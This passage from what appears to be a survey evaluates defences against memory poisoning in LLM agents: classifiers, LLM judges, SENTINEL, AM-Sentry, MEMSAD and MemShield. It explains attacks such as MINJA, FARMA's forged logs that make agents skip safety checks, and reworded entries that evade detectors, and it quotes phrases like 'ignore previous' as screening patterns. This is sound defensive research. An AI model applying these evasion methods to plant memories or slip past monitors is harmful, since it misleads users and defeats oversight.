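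In Liu's experiment, the ranking of classifiers by false-positive rate was similar on AgentDojo and τ-bench, with a correlation of 0.67. The correlation for detection rate was only 0.28 and could have been chance. However, false alarms on ordinary prose did not predict false alarms on tool results. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 30.1% of AgentDojo's outputs. A team that wants to know how often a classifier would flag its agent's memory writes should therefore test it on those writes, which requires no attacks.

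### Classifiers and memory writes

Even a perfect detector of instructions would be poor at detecting memory poisoning. It would flag the user's request for French and the rule about running tests in (e), which are both legitimate instructions. It would also miss the false payments contact in (d), which is an attack but contains no instruction, much like the 360 false memories that got past the Aegis pipeline. Dash and colleagues conclude more generally that defences built to find explicit malicious instructions don't cover attacks without a detectable pattern.

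The website's request for trust in (b) is an instruction, but not the kind that classifiers detect most easily. AgentDojo's attack templates explicitly order the model to do things such as ignore its previous instructions, and all of them aim at an action such as sending money. BIPIA includes a group of attacks that ask for a harmless task unrelated to the user's. PIGuard, which was trained on BIPIA, caught 93% of these. The next best classifier, the first Prompt Guard, caught 39%, and no other method in Liu's test caught more than 20%. A polite request to remember a website is probably closer to these BIPIA attacks than to an order to transfer money.

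At least one project, *MemSentry* (2026), has trained classifiers on memory writes. It uses 1,000 scenarios written by GPT-4: 400 harmless preferences and facts, 300 security-sensitive operations for a person to review, and 300 poisoning attacks. It trains the classifiers on a random 700 and tests them on the other 300. These scenarios fit the problem much better than a collection of jailbreaks, but the random split has the weakness Fomin describes, because one model wrote both sets to the same specification. Only about 120 of the test scenarios are harmless, so a classifier that raises no false alarms in the test could still have a false-positive rate of 2.5% on similar text, and a higher rate on what real users ask their agents to remember.

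Nobody has published verdicts on the six example writes, so the table below gives likely verdicts based on the results above. It assumes that the classifier sees the original text, whoever supplied it. The first column is for an older classifier with a strong bias towards trigger words, and the second for a newer one with few false alarms, such as Prompt Guard 2.

| Case | Classifier biased towards trigger words | Newer classifier with few false alarms |
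|---|---|---|
| (a) user asks for answers in French | probably flagged, false alarm | probably no alarm |
| (b) web page asks for trust | probably flagged, correctly | uncertain, quite possibly missed |
| (c) "this repository uses pnpm" | probably no alarm, unless the file's format triggers one | no alarm |
| (d) false payments contact | probably missed | missed |
| (e) "run tests before committing" | possibly flagged, false alarm | probably no alarm |
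| (f) add-on's standing rule | probably flagged, correctly | flagged if worded as an explicit order to the agent, otherwise possibly missed |

If the classifier sees only the finished memory entry, (b) is harder to catch, because the agent may already have reworded the request as a plain statement.

As with the phrase rules, screening only text from outside would avoid the false alarms on (a) and (e). Some classifiers can also take the source into account. Sheltron, one of the newer ones in Liu's test, accepts a label for the kind of text being screened. Labelling tool results correctly, instead of as "other", reduced its false-positive rate from 28.6% to 10.6% on AgentDojo's harmless outputs and from 85.6% to 4.4% on τ-bench. Adding the user's request as well raised the τ-bench rate to 69.7%, though Sheltron's documentation doesn't describe that use and the model may not have been trained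 for it.

*Hidden in Memory* (2026) describes a defence that relies on the source of a request and uses no classifier. The researchers instructed the assistant not to form memories because of instructions in outside content. The strongest versions reduced successful planting to almost zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1, and the assistants still saved what users directly asked them to save. The protection varied between models and did not reliably withstand adapted attacks, but the assistant could see whether a request to remember something came from the user or from a document, information that most classifiers lack.

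## Language models as judges of new memories

A developer can tell a language-model judge a memory's source by including it in the prompt. The judge that *MemPoison* tests receives a proposed memory, a label for its source and a shortened summary of the store's existing contents. It returns a risk score, a decision to admit or block the entry, and a brief reason. It is not given the later requests that the memory might affect. Some systems use a judge at retrieval instead. In a setup that *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) uses for comparison, an auditor model cleans the retrieved memories before the agent reads them.

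A judge can follow a written policy without training examples, but it is slow. One GPT-4o-mini decision took about 1.2 seconds in the tests for *Proof-of-Execution Memory*, while rules run in microseconds.

### Poisoning a shared store through ordinary questions

Several tests of judges use an attack called MINJA, from *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025). It targets agents whose users share one memory. Such an agent stores each question with the reasoning it used to answer, and later retrieves the records most similar to a new question as worked examples. The attacker is an ordinary user with no direct access to the memory. They ask normal-looking questions with added text that leads the agent to reason as if, for instance, one patient's data had moved to another patient's record. Over several questions they shorten the added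 text, until the memory contains an ordinary question with wrong reasoning attached. When a doctor later asks about the first patient, the agent may copy that reasoning and return the second patient's prescriptions.

A label that says only "from a user" does not help here, because the attacker is one.

Dong and colleagues report that the agent produced the wrong reasoning, and so stored it, for an average of 98.2% of the attacker's questions. Later questions from other users triggered that reasoning 76.8% of the time, ranging from 57.0% on MIMIC-III, a set of hospital records, to 98.9% for a shopping agent.

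Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, summarise these results as an injection rate over 95% and an attack success rate over 70%, and call the conditions idealised. They repeated the attack on a health-record agent with 50 different wordings, first with an empty memory store and then with six legitimate records in it, two of them about the targeted patient. The table shows the results of these tests.

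| Legitimate records in store | Records retrieved per question | GPT-4o-mini, injection | GPT-4o-mini, attack success | Llama 3.1 8B, injection | Llama 3.1 8B, attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 100% | 62% | 100% | 53% |
| 6 | 3 | 27% | 7% | about 100% | 0% |
| 6 | 5 | 50% | 20% | 94% | 13% |
| 6 | 10 | 100% | 38% | 98% | 27% |

Six records were enough to make the attack mostly fail when the agent retrieved three at a time. For GPT-4o-mini, "injection" here seems to mean that a poisoned record reached the agent's context, since Sunil and colleagues attribute the drop to the agent retrieving such records less often. In the last two rows the attacker asked four questions instead of two. If each test began with the same six records, the store then held ten, so retrieving ten returned every record, including all the poisoned ones.

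Sunil and colleagues conclude that the attack would be very hard in a hospital system with millions of records. Dong and colleagues' tests suggest that the subject of the records matters more than their number. They mixed the attacker's questions with up to 100 harmless ones, none of them about the person or product under attack. Increasing the harmless questions from 25 to 100 cut attack success from 68.9% to 31.1% on MIMIC-III, but only from 95.6% to 88.9% on eICU, a second set of hospital records, and success hardly fell for the shopping agent. Two correct records about the right patient may therefore protect better than a hundred about other people, but a newly admitted patient would have no such records. Sunil and colleagues' result also comes from only one pair of patients and one question.

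### One judge, two instructions

Dong and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to flag malicious questions, using two prompts. The specific prompt described the trick used against the health-record agents, which was claiming that one patient's data is stored under another's name. The general prompt asked the model to flag anything that might contain a risk. The last column of the table shows the general prompt's precision, calculated with the formula from the first section.

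| Agent | Attacks flagged, specific prompt | Attacks flagged, general prompt | Harmless questions flagged, general prompt | Precision at a 1% base rate, general prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health records, MIMIC-III | 97% | 91% | 68% | 1% |
| Health records, eICU | 96% | 90% | 6% | 13% |
| Shopping | 0% | 39% | 0% | at least 6% |
| Exam questions | 0% | 32% | 4% | 8% |

The specific prompt catches nearly all the attacks it describes and none of the others, so it works like a keyword rule. Dong and colleagues do not report how many harmless questions it flagged.

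The general prompt covers more attacks, but its false-positive rate is less predictable. With the same judge, prompt and type of agent, it flagged 34 of 50 harmless questions on the MIMIC-III hospital records and 3 of 50 on the eICU records. Testing on the eICU questions alone would not have revealed the high rate on MIMIC-III. The shopping agent's false-positive rate of zero comes from only 50 questions, so the true rate could be as high as 5.8%.

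### A trust score that refused everything, and one that trusted poison

Sunil and colleagues built a more elaborate defence, in which a score from 0 to 1 decides whether the agent may store a record. It works in four steps:

1. **Screening the question.** The system looks for odd control characters and for phrases such as "Knowledge:", "refer" and "ignore previous". If these don't settle the matter, a language model classifies the question. The agent never answers a high-risk question.
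2. **Scoring the answer.** The agent answers by writing a short program that queries the database. A guard model checks whether the program is safe, whether it is relevant to the question, and whether its result agrees with the correct answer. Each failed check takes a fixed penalty off the trust score.
3. **Adjusting the score.** The system checks the answer against the dataset again, can rerun the program in isolation, and looks for typical poisoning phrases, such as an order to use one patient's number in place of another's. It stores the record only if the final score is high enough.
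4. **Filtering at retrieval.** The score shrinks as the record ages. The system ignores records whose reduced score is below a threshold, and ranks the others by similarity and trust.

Some of this would be difficult to use in a real hospital, where "refer" is an everyday word. The comparison with the correct answer works in an experiment because the dataset contains the answers, but a doctor asks the agent because nobody has the answer to hand.

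The age penalty lowers trust in true and false records alike. The paper gives no rate for it, but if trust halved every 90 days and the threshold were 0.5, a record that started at 1.0 would drop out after 90 days and one that started at 0.6 after about 24. This would happen whether the record contained a planted redirection or a patient's real allergy. Dong and colleagues add that an attacker can plant a record shortly before the victim asks, when trust in it has hardly fallen.

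Sunil and colleagues tested the defence on 101 poisoned questions, once with GPT-4o-mini and once with Gemini 2.0 Flash. In each run the same model acted as both agent and guard.

With GPT-4o-mini, the memory check refused all 23 records that reached it, so nothing entered the store, poisoned or not. The records scored 0.28 on average, and none scored above 0.4. Only two of the poisoned questions appear among the refusals, probably because the earlier screening had stopped most of the rest. If the other 21 records were harmless, fewer than one refusal in ten was correct.

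With Gemini, 151 records reached the check. The check gave 82 a perfect 1.0 and stored them, and refused the other 69, which scored between 0.28 and 0.40. Of the stored records, 54 were poisoned. All 54 contained the marker "Knowledge:", which is on step 1's list of suspicious phrases, so the keyword check evidently did not stop them either.

The paper does not report how many of the 69 refused records were poisoned, but the total of 151 is consistent with 101 poisoned records and 50 harmless ones. If that is right, the check refused 47 of the poisoned records (47%) and 22 of the harmless ones (44%). Poisoned records would then have made up 67% of the records before the check and 66% of those that passed it, so the score would have barely separated poisoned records from harmless ones.

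The paper recommends calibrating the threshold more carefully. That would not have helped in the Gemini run, where no record scored between 0.40 and 1.0, so every threshold in that range gives the same result. Any threshold low enough to admit more harmless records would also have admitted all 54 poisoned ones. In the GPT-4o-mini run, a lower threshold would have admitted some records, but the published scores don't show whether the harmless ones ranked higher. The filter at retrieval could not correct the mistake either. In a simulation with a threshold of 0.5, it removed none of Gemini's 82 records because they all still had a score of 1.0. Nobody has therefore shown that the age penalty works, since one run left no records in the store to age and the other gave the poisoned records the maximum score.

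Sunil and colleagues describe the result as a "confidence filter" that measures how sure the model is. The attacks gave reasons for the switch between patients, such as a hospital having merged two records. A judge that reads only this explanation has to decide whether it sounds reasonable, and it does because hospitals do merge duplicate records.

### Comparing memories with each other

A-MemGuard, a defence that Wei and colleagues published in 2025, compares related memories instead of judging whether each one sounds reasonable on its own. According to *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026), the system retrieves several related memories, has the model reason from each one separately, and treats disagreement between the results as a sign of an attack. If four past cases lead the agent to check a patient's number before importing data and a fifth leads it to skip the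 check, the system treats the fifth as suspect. It then leaves out that memory and saves a "lesson" about it, which it can consult before later actions.

This comparison needs several memories that bear on the same decision. The adapted version of A-MemGuard in the *MemForm* benchmark (2026) skips it when there is only one record, because consensus is undefined for a single record. The false payments contact in (d) would often be the only relevant record. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) say the method does not apply at all to memories that store facts, because facts come with no reasoning to compare. Even when there are several memories, a correct update can raise a false alarm because it disagrees with the older entries, as can also happen with Forcepoint's contradiction signal.

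An attacker who can write several entries can also supply the majority. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack called FARMA that does this. It assumes the attacker can write to the store, for example through a compromised plugin. The planted entries look like the agent's own work log and list some safety check as already completed, and later entries cite the earlier ones as precedent. The agent then skips the check because its records list it as done.

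Against a health-record agent, FARMA succeeded in all 50 trials on each of three models. A-MemGuard did not reduce that rate, whether it used lightweight rules or a language model as judge. On two other agents, the rule-based version reduced attack success only from 52% to 46% and from 48% to 38%.

### SENTINEL's five signals

Karamchandani and colleagues' own defence, SENTINEL, scores entries for signs of forged reasoning. It isn't a language-model judge, because they wanted a check that adds less than a millisecond to each write. Four simple filters look at keywords, sources and known patterns. The fifth part, the Reasoning Guard, does nearly all the work against FARMA. Without it, the attack succeeded every time on the health-record agent, and with the guard alone it never did. The guard combines five signals:

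- **Provenance anomaly:** text from an outside source is written as if it were the agent's own reasoning.
- **Self-reference mismatch:** an entry cites more earlier runs than the store contains.
- **Suspicious pattern density:** an entry contains many stock phrases, such as "established pattern".
- **Implausible claims:** an entry reports a perfect record over a large number of runs.
- **Structure:** an entry opens in one of the ways typical of forged logs.

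Each signal has a value from 0 to 1 and a weight of 0.2. The guard rejects an entry if the weighted sum is above 0.5, so at least three signals must be above zero. This means the guard won't reject a legitimate log for containing only one or two of these features.

SENTINEL reduced FARMA's success from 100% to 0% on the health-record agent with all three models, from 48% to 0% on a shopping agent, and from 52% to 6% on a question-answering agent. It flagged none of 326 harmless entries. By the first section's formula, its actual false-positive rate on similar entries could be as high as about 0.9%. At that rate, if 1% of entries were attacks and SENTINEL caught them all, about half of its alarms could be false.

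The harmless entries were also easy ones. Karamchandani and colleagues wrote 26 of them and took the other 300 from agents that started with clean memories. Two of the signals detect mentions of previous runs, which an agent without a history has little reason to make. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* tested a reproduction of SENTINEL on genuine notes in three styles, one of which resembled an audit log. SENTINEL rejected the notes in that style, and agents lost about 33% of their legitimate shortcuts. In a smaller test, on an agent built with the LangChain framework, they lost 50%. These percentages depend on how many audit-style notes the researchers included, and they were promoting a rival defence, though companies that take safety checks seriously do tend to write audit logs.

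The list of suspicious phrases came from FARMA's templates, so the high detection rate is for an attack that SENTINEL's developers wrote themselves. When they reworded the attack using their knowledge of the signals, SENTINEL gave no significant protection. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* reports the same result on three models. On GPT-4o, the reworded attack succeeded in 98% of trials without a defence and in 100% with SENTINEL. The reworded entries were plain sentences saying that a source had been processed before, which honest agents also write. Karamchandani and colleagues suggest adding a language-model judge to assess what an entry claims.

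### AM-Sentry's policies

Torres and colleagues tested a judge of this kind on five memory systems and four models. Their attack, GhostWriter, arrives by email or calendar invitation. One example message says that a new colleague handles records and wants to be included in correspondence with a client. Without a defence, about 98% of such messages entered memory, and about 60% later changed what the agent did.

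With a ChatGPT model as the guard, PromptArmor flagged 85% of the attacks that gave orders but only 6% of those that politely described a new arrangement. The results below are for the polite attacks.

Torres and colleagues' defence, AM-Sentry, offers three policies for saving memories. The simplest, S1, asks the judge only whether a memory is likely to be useful. S2 asks it for four scores between 0 and 1, for the origin of a memory (o), the reliability of its information (r), its type (t) and its usefulness for future tasks (u). Ordinary code then calculates two numbers:

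usefulness = 0.6u + 0.4r

vulnerability = t × (1 − o)

The system stores a memory if its usefulness is above 0.4 and its vulnerability is below 0.6. The type score is 1.0 for an instruction, 0.5 for a preference, 0.1 for contact information and 0 for a fact. The origin score is 1.0 for the user, 0.5 for a client's email, 0.2 for an untrusted email and 0 for an unknown source. An instruction in an untrusted email therefore has a vulnerability of 0.8, while the same instruction from the user has a vulnerability of 0.

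The weakness is the low vulnerability score for contact information, which can never exceed 0.1, wherever the information comes from. If the judge considers a contact essential (u = 1), its usefulness score is at least 0.6 even with no trust, so S2 stores it. Yet the paper's own example of GhostWriter is an email that gives a false new address for a colleague.

S3 is stricter. The judge scores each memory on seven items, and the system immediately rejects a memory that scores below 0.6 on the first, its potential for harm. Otherwise, the code combines the other six scores, giving more weight to sensitivity and source than to contradictions, instructions, verifiability and future use. A second judge then looks for signs that the memory's text manipulated the first one. This second judge receives the scores and information about the source, so the attacker's wording has less chance to influence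 it.

The table applies both policies to the six example writes. It assumes that the judge rates each entry as essential and that edits to instruction files also go through AM-Sentry.

| Case | Vulnerability under S2 | Result under S2 | Likely result under S3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) user asks for answers in French | 0 | stored, correctly | possibly refused, false alarm |
| (b) web page asks for trust | 0.8 | refused, correctly | refused, correctly |
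| (c) "this repository uses pnpm" | 0 | stored, correctly | probably stored, correctly |
| (d) false payments contact | at most 0.1 | stored, missed | probably refused, correctly |
| (e) "run tests before committing" | 0 | stored, correctly | possibly refused, false alarm |
| (f) add-on's standing rule | 0.8 to 1.0 | refused, correctly | refused, correctly |

The doubt about (a) and (e) comes from the checklist, which gives the lowest score for harm to anything that "could change agent behavior". A user's standing request is meant to do that, and the low score leads to rejection before the system considers the source. A sensible judge might make allowances for the user, but the written rule doesn't require this.

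### Fewer attacks, and the cost in usefulness

With S2, most of the polite attacks still got into memory. Even the lowest rates, for some memory systems with Gemini and ChatGPT, were about 70%. S3 reduced the average to 15% for ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Gemini, but Llama 3.1 8B still let in 77%. With S1, Llama instead blocked harmful and harmless memories indiscriminately. This one small model therefore showed both of the failures that Sunil and colleagues saw on different models.

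AM-Sentry can also screen memories at retrieval. A judge drops an entry if it is irrelevant to the request, contains instructions or unverifiable claims from an untrusted source, or contradicts trusted information. With both S3 and this screen, attacks changed the agent's behaviour in fewer than 12% of cases on average, or 20% with Llama.

Torres and colleagues measured how much the policy harmed ordinary work by simulating a working week of 32 emails and calendar events, followed by questions and tasks. With the memory system A-Mem, stricter settings reduced the similarity between the agent's answers and the reference answers by only 0.01 to 0.04 on most models, and the agent still generally chose the right tools. The performance of ExpeL, which stores past sequences of actions instead of facts, declined more as the policy became stricter.

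These results are encouraging, but they do not give a false-positive rate, because the paper does not count how many legitimate memories each policy refused. An agent can answer well without a refused memory if no question depends on it. The week consists of emails and invitations, so it does not test standing requests from the user such as (a). All five sample events in the paper come from inside the user's company, while the two sample attacks come from an outside vendor. If the other events are similar, a judge could do well just by treating messages from outsiders as suspect, and a company whose suppliers write to it every day would see more false alarms. The authors chose the weights by intuition and did not test attackers who knew about the defence.

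### Facts a judge has no means of checking

S3 would probably reject the false payments contact, but it would probably also reject the supplier's real contact if it arrived in the same kind of document. Forcepoint's risk score similarly failed to distinguish genuine bank details from forged ones. The judge can identify payments as sensitive and the sender as unfamiliar, but it can't determine which address belongs to the supplier.

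A larger model may be able to detect a false public claim from its training data, but not a false claim about who works for a small supplier. The pipeline that missed all of Karunanidhi's false memories included a language-model stage intended for untrusted content, and the memories were labelled as untrusted.

In such cases, a judge lacks evidence from any source other than the attacker. Sunil and colleagues propose checking a protected database whenever a text claims that one patient's records have moved to another's. That would separate a real merger from an invented one, whatever reasons the text gives. For (d), the equivalent is the company's own supplier list. False alarms would then depend on how current the list is, since a supplier's new employee would fail the check until somebody added them.

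*Proof-of-Execution Memory* (PoEM) applies the idea to claims about the agent's own past work. Trusted code outside the model keeps a log, protected by a secret key, of the safety steps that have actually run. When the agent tries to skip a step because its memory records that the step is done, PoEM checks the log for that step and subject. If it finds no match, the agent has to carry out the step. In tests with three models and three types of task, no forged entry led to a skipped step, and PoEM never blocked a skip that the log supported. Always repeating the safety step, regardless of memory, also stopped every attack but prevented every legitimate skip.

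PoEM protects only the decisions a developer connects to it, and a logged check stays valid indefinitely unless the developer sets an expiry date. It records only that a step took place, so for (d) it could confirm that the agent had looked up the contact in the supplier list before paying, but not that the list was correct.

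## Detecting entries that look unusual

Logs and supplier lists help only with claims that somebody has recorded elsewhere. For other entries, an anomaly detector can compare the new text with what normally goes into the agent's memory. It needs a sample of legitimate entries, but no examples of attacks and no written policy. The hard part is choosing a measure of "unusual" that distinguishes attacks from legitimate new information.

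### Distance from the other memories

The obvious way to detect an unusual entry is to measure how far its embedding lies from those of legitimate entries. In *MEMSAD*, Gowda (2026) tested two standard versions of this measure on a store of 1,000 entries. The first uses the distance from the centre of the legitimate entries, adjusted for their spread. It caught every planted entry but also flagged 96.4% of the legitimate ones. The second uses the distance to the ten nearest legitimate entries. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.53 for two of the three attacks, hardly better than guessing.

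Gowda blames the variety of entries in the store, which held reminders, calendar events, preferences, settings and facts. A dentist's appointment has little in common with a database setting, so an entry's distance from the rest is weak evidence that it was planted. This problem affects any novelty filter, including the one in the MemPoison benchmark.

*Proof-of-Execution Memory* reports a similar failure. The researchers gave each of an agent's notes a familiarity score based on the words it shared with the agent's ordinary notes about other subjects. Genuine notes scored between 0.111 and 0.286, and reworded forgeries between 0.100 and 0.294, so some forgeries scored as more familiar than genuine notes. With a threshold that did not flag genuine notes, the detector flagged 6 of 24 attack variants. Embeddings might separate the two groups better than word overlap does.

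An odd entry can also be harmless. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that retrieves five memories before it books a flight. One is harmless but has high perplexity, meaning that a language model assigns its wording a low probability. Another looks routine but supplies an attacker's payment address. Only neutralising the routine-looking entry stops the agent from leaking the user's credentials.

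### Closeness to the user's questions

MEMSAD, Gowda's own detector, measures something else. Because most systems retrieve the entries closest to the user's question, an attacker has an incentive to write text that lies unusually close to the questions they expect. MEMSAD looks for that closeness when the agent tries to save an entry:

1. It keeps a rolling list of recent questions and computes their embeddings.
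2. It measures the new entry's cosine similarity to each question. This is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and around 0 when they are unrelated.
3. It averages the highest of these similarities with their mean.
4. It rejects the entry if the result is too high compared with the scores of legitimate entries.

The threshold comes from a calibration set of 50 legitimate entries:

threshold = mean score + 2 × standard deviation

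If the scores followed a bell curve, about 2.3% of legitimate entries would exceed this.

Averaging helps catch an entry that is fairly close to many questions, but it makes an entry aimed at a single question harder to catch. Suppose an entry has a similarity of 0.70 to its target question and an average similarity of 0.20 to all the recent questions. Its score is the average of the two, 0.45, which is below the threshold of about 0.48 that Gowda reports for the 1,000-entry store, so the entry would not be flagged.

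Legitimate entries can score high too. If a developer keeps asking which package manager a project uses, the note most worth saving is one that answers the question, and that note will score high because it closely matches the question.

### What the theorem guarantees

The simplest version of the score uses only the highest similarity. Gowda proves that if an attacker lowers this score through any small, continuous change to an entry's embedding, the entry also becomes less similar to the closest question, and so less likely to be retrieved. This result is almost immediate, because the detector and the retriever measure the same thing. Gowda also proves the more informative converse, that if a detector's score does not always rise with that similarity, there is some continuous path along which an entry becomes easier to retrieve and harder to detect.

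A second result guarantees detection when the planted entry's similarity to the target question exceeds that of the closest legitimate entry by more than two standard deviations plus an allowance for calibration error. In Gowda's tests, the required margin was about 0.08 for MINJA, the attack through ordinary questions. An entry with a margin of 0.05 would still rank first in the search results, but the guarantee wouldn't cover it.

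The results also rest on several assumptions:

- The embedding model gives every text a vector of the same length, and small changes to it have smooth effects.
- The targeted question is already in the recent history and is not an outlier there. Gowda notes that a colluding user who fills the history with odd questions removes the guarantee.
- For the averaged score that MEMSAD actually uses, lowering the mean similarity must not work too strongly against lowering the highest one.
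- The system chooses memories by similarity, so the results do not cover instruction files or core memory blocks.

*SMSR* (2026), which describes a defence based on signed entries, claims to prove that no defence without provenance can certify safety against an attacker who adapts. This is compatible with Gowda's certificate, because that certificate applies only when the attacker leaves a large enough gap.

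### A perfect score from another detector

Gowda's main result is a detection rate of 1.00 and a false-positive rate of 0.00 for a composite defence that includes MEMSAD. Gowda tested it on the store of 1,000 synthetic entries, planting 10 entries from MINJA, 5 from AgentPoison and 15 from InjecMEM. AgentPoison works when the user's question contains a trigger phrase, while InjecMEM uses broad text that matches many questions.

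| Defence | AgentPoison caught | MINJA caught | InjecMEM caught | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Text patterns | 60% | 40% | 80% | 10% |
| Fixed probe questions | 100% | 7% | 60% | 1% |
| MEMSAD | 0% | 40% | 20% | 0% |
| Composite | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The composite rejects an entry if the watermark, MEMSAD or the probe questions flag it. The watermark is a provenance check. The system hides a statistical pattern in the wording of each entry it writes and rejects entries that lack the pattern. The watermark alone gets a perfect score, so the composite's result is not evidence that anomaly detection works.

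The watermark works only if poisoned entries bypass the normal writing process. In MINJA, the agent writes the poisoned entry itself, and Gowda warns that the watermark fails silently when agents store text automatically. Without the watermark, the composite could catch at most 47% of the MINJA entries, and only if MEMSAD and the probe questions never flagged the same one. The paper credits MEMSAD with the composite's perfect result on MINJA, but in its own comparison MEMSAD catches only 40% of the entries.

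The composite's false-positive rate can't be zero either, because the composite flags everything the probe questions flag, including 1% of legitimate entries. Gowda elsewhere puts the composite's rate at no more than 4%. If 1% of writes were attacks and the composite caught them all, precision would be about 50% at a false-positive rate of 1% and about 20% at 4%.

MEMSAD alone flagged no legitimate entries in 20 trials of 1,000 entries each, and Gowda gives 0.4% as the upper limit on its false-positive rate. At that rate, if MINJA-like attacks poisoned 1% of writes, about half of its alarms would be real. Its detection rates are much less certain because they come from few planted entries. For example, it caught 80% of a set of five MINJA entries but 40% of a larger set.

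For AgentPoison, detection rises from 0% to 100% if the calibration questions include the attacker's trigger phrase. A defender would not normally know the phrase before the attack.

### Synonyms and blunt commands

Gowda also proves a limit on how much replacing words with synonyms can change the score. Embedding models learn to place paraphrases close together, so each replacement hardly moves the embedding. If each one moves it by at most ε, then r replacements change both the score and the similarity to the target question by at most r × ε. With about five replacements per entry and an ε of 0.004, the change is at most 0.02. The rewording therefore hardly changes the score, and the entry stays just as easy to retrieve.

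In the tests, 80 to 100% of reworded entries evaded MEMSAD and were still retrieved as often as before. The bound alone doesn't explain this, because an entry that scored 0.10 above the threshold before rewording would still be at least 0.08 above it afterwards. Only entries very near the threshold can fall below it. The evasion figures may include entries that MEMSAD would have missed anyway, and in another comparison in the paper it still caught 80% of reworded MINJA entries. A second version, MEMSAD+, also checks patterns of letters, which synonyms do change. It caught 40% of reworded InjecMEM entries where the original caught none, but Gowda gives no false-positive rate for it.

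For comparison, Gowda asked GPT-4o-mini to classify entries as legitimate or poisoned. It made no mistakes on 20 poisoned and 50 legitimate entries for each attack, but took about 1.2 seconds per entry, compared with about a millisecond for MEMSAD. Gowda explains that the planted entries contained blunt commands, such as orders to override all safety checks, which a language model easily recognises. GPT-4o-mini would probably make mistakes on more politely worded entries, given Dash and colleagues' results on attacks without such markers. At its usual settings, MEMSAD missed most of the blunt entries, even though they had not been written to sound harmless.

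### Looking for coordination

A planted entry may look normal on its own but less so next to others from the same attacker. *MemShield* (Deshmukh, Das and Kiran, 2026), a workshop presentation from Samsung's semiconductor research centre in Bengaluru, describes a detector that looks for signs of a coordinated attack. It first examines who wrote related memories and when, whereas *A-MemGuard* compares what they claim.

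It works on the batch of entries that the system retrieves for a question, usually four, and has three stages. The first is a calculation based on three numbers between 0 and 1:

- **Timing:** the share of pairs in the batch that date from within a set period of each other.
- **Writers:** 1 minus the number of different writers divided by the number of entries.
- **Context:** the largest share of entries with the same context label, such as a session name.

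In the presentation's example, somebody asks whether a vegan could eat a Reuben sandwich, which normally contains corned beef. In three of the four retrieved entries, the answer is yes, and the fourth is a genuine definition. The three come from one writer, share a session label and are dated within four seconds of each other. Three of the six possible pairs are therefore close in time, which gives a timing score of 0.50. Two writers for four entries gives another 0.50, and three entries out of four sharing a label gives 0.75. A weighted combination produces a score of 0.91, which is above the threshold of 0.78, so MemShield flags the batch without calling a language model.

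If the first stage finds nothing, a language-model judge reads each entry along with its writer, time and label, and estimates the probability that the entry is malicious. MemShield flags the batch if the highest of these estimates exceeds a calibrated threshold. Otherwise, the third stage lets the batch through.

Deshmukh and colleagues tested this with four language models as the judge, three retrieval models and four datasets. Each of the 48 combinations had 30 clean batches and 60 poisoned ones.

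| Judge | Attacks caught, judge alone | Attacks caught, MemShield | False-positive rate, MemShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 31% | 99% | 12.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 99% | 10.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 56% | 99% | 9.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 0% | 99% | 6.4% |
| Average | 38% | 99% | 9.6% |

The first stage alone also caught 99% of attacks, so the judge added almost nothing to detection in these tests, but it probably added false alarms. Mistral's judge never flagged an attack because its threshold was at the maximum, so its 6.4% false alarm rate must come from the first stage. The rate was three to six percentage points higher with the other models.

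At the average rates, if 1% of batches were poisoned, only about 9% of alarms would be real. An agent that retrieved 50 clean batches a day would raise about five false alarms a day, each casting doubt on four memories.

Deshmukh and colleagues also report that MemShield makes 67.8% fewer judge calls than judging every entry. Almost all of that reduction occurs because two thirds of the test batches were poisoned and the first stage stopped nearly all of them. Most clean batches go on to the judge. If 1% of batches were poisoned and the first stage flagged 5% of the clean ones, the rate its threshold is set to produce, MemShield would make about 6% fewer calls.

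Attackers who know about the detector can avoid some of its signals. Detection fell to 87% when they spread their entries over time, to 73% when they used different writers, and to 47% when they evaded all three signals. Detection also rose with the number of poisoned entries among those retrieved, from 73% with two to 100% with four. The detector doesn't cover single planted entries, because they give its first stage nothing to compare.

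The metadata also has to be correct. *MAPLE-Guard* (2026), a defence for groups of agents that also relies on records of who wrote what, acknowledges that its tests do not cover an attacker who forges those records. In MemShield's tests, the attacker varied the writers and times of entries, but the records of both were accurate.

False alarms are the larger worry for a personal agent. Suppose a user spends one session telling the agent about a new project, and the agent stores four facts. They have the same writer, time and session label, so the timing and context scores are both 1.00 and the writers score is 0.75. All three scores are at least as high as in the sandwich attack. If a developer recalibrated the first stage on such sessions, the higher threshold would let the sandwich attack through. MemShield makes more sense for a store that many people write to, where four matching entries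 from one account are unusual.

### A guaranteed limit on false alarms

MemShield sets the judge's threshold using split-conformal calibration, a statistical method that limits false alarms without assuming that scores follow any particular distribution. The method works with any score, including MEMSAD's.

Take n legitimate entries, compute their scores and sort them from lowest to highest. To flag at most a share α of new legitimate entries, calculate

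j = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. The threshold is the j-th smallest score, and the detector flags a new entry if its score is higher.

The proof needs one assumption, that the new legitimate entry is exchangeable with the n old ones. This means that any order of the n + 1 entries is equally likely, so nothing marks out the new one. If no scores are tied, its score is then equally likely to take any rank from 1 to n + 1. The detector flags it only if its rank is higher than j, and there are n + 1 − j such ranks. The probability of a false alarm is therefore

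(n + 1 − j) / (n + 1)

Because j is at least (n + 1)(1 − α), this is at most α. Ties can only make a false alarm less likely.

With n = 99 and α = 0.05, j is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the threshold is the 95th smallest score. The detector flags a new legitimate entry if its score ranks 96th to 100th among all 100 scores, which has a probability of 5%. A limit of 5% needs at least 19 calibration entries, because j would be larger than n with fewer entries. A limit of 0.5%, which would be more useful when attacks are rare, needs at least 199.

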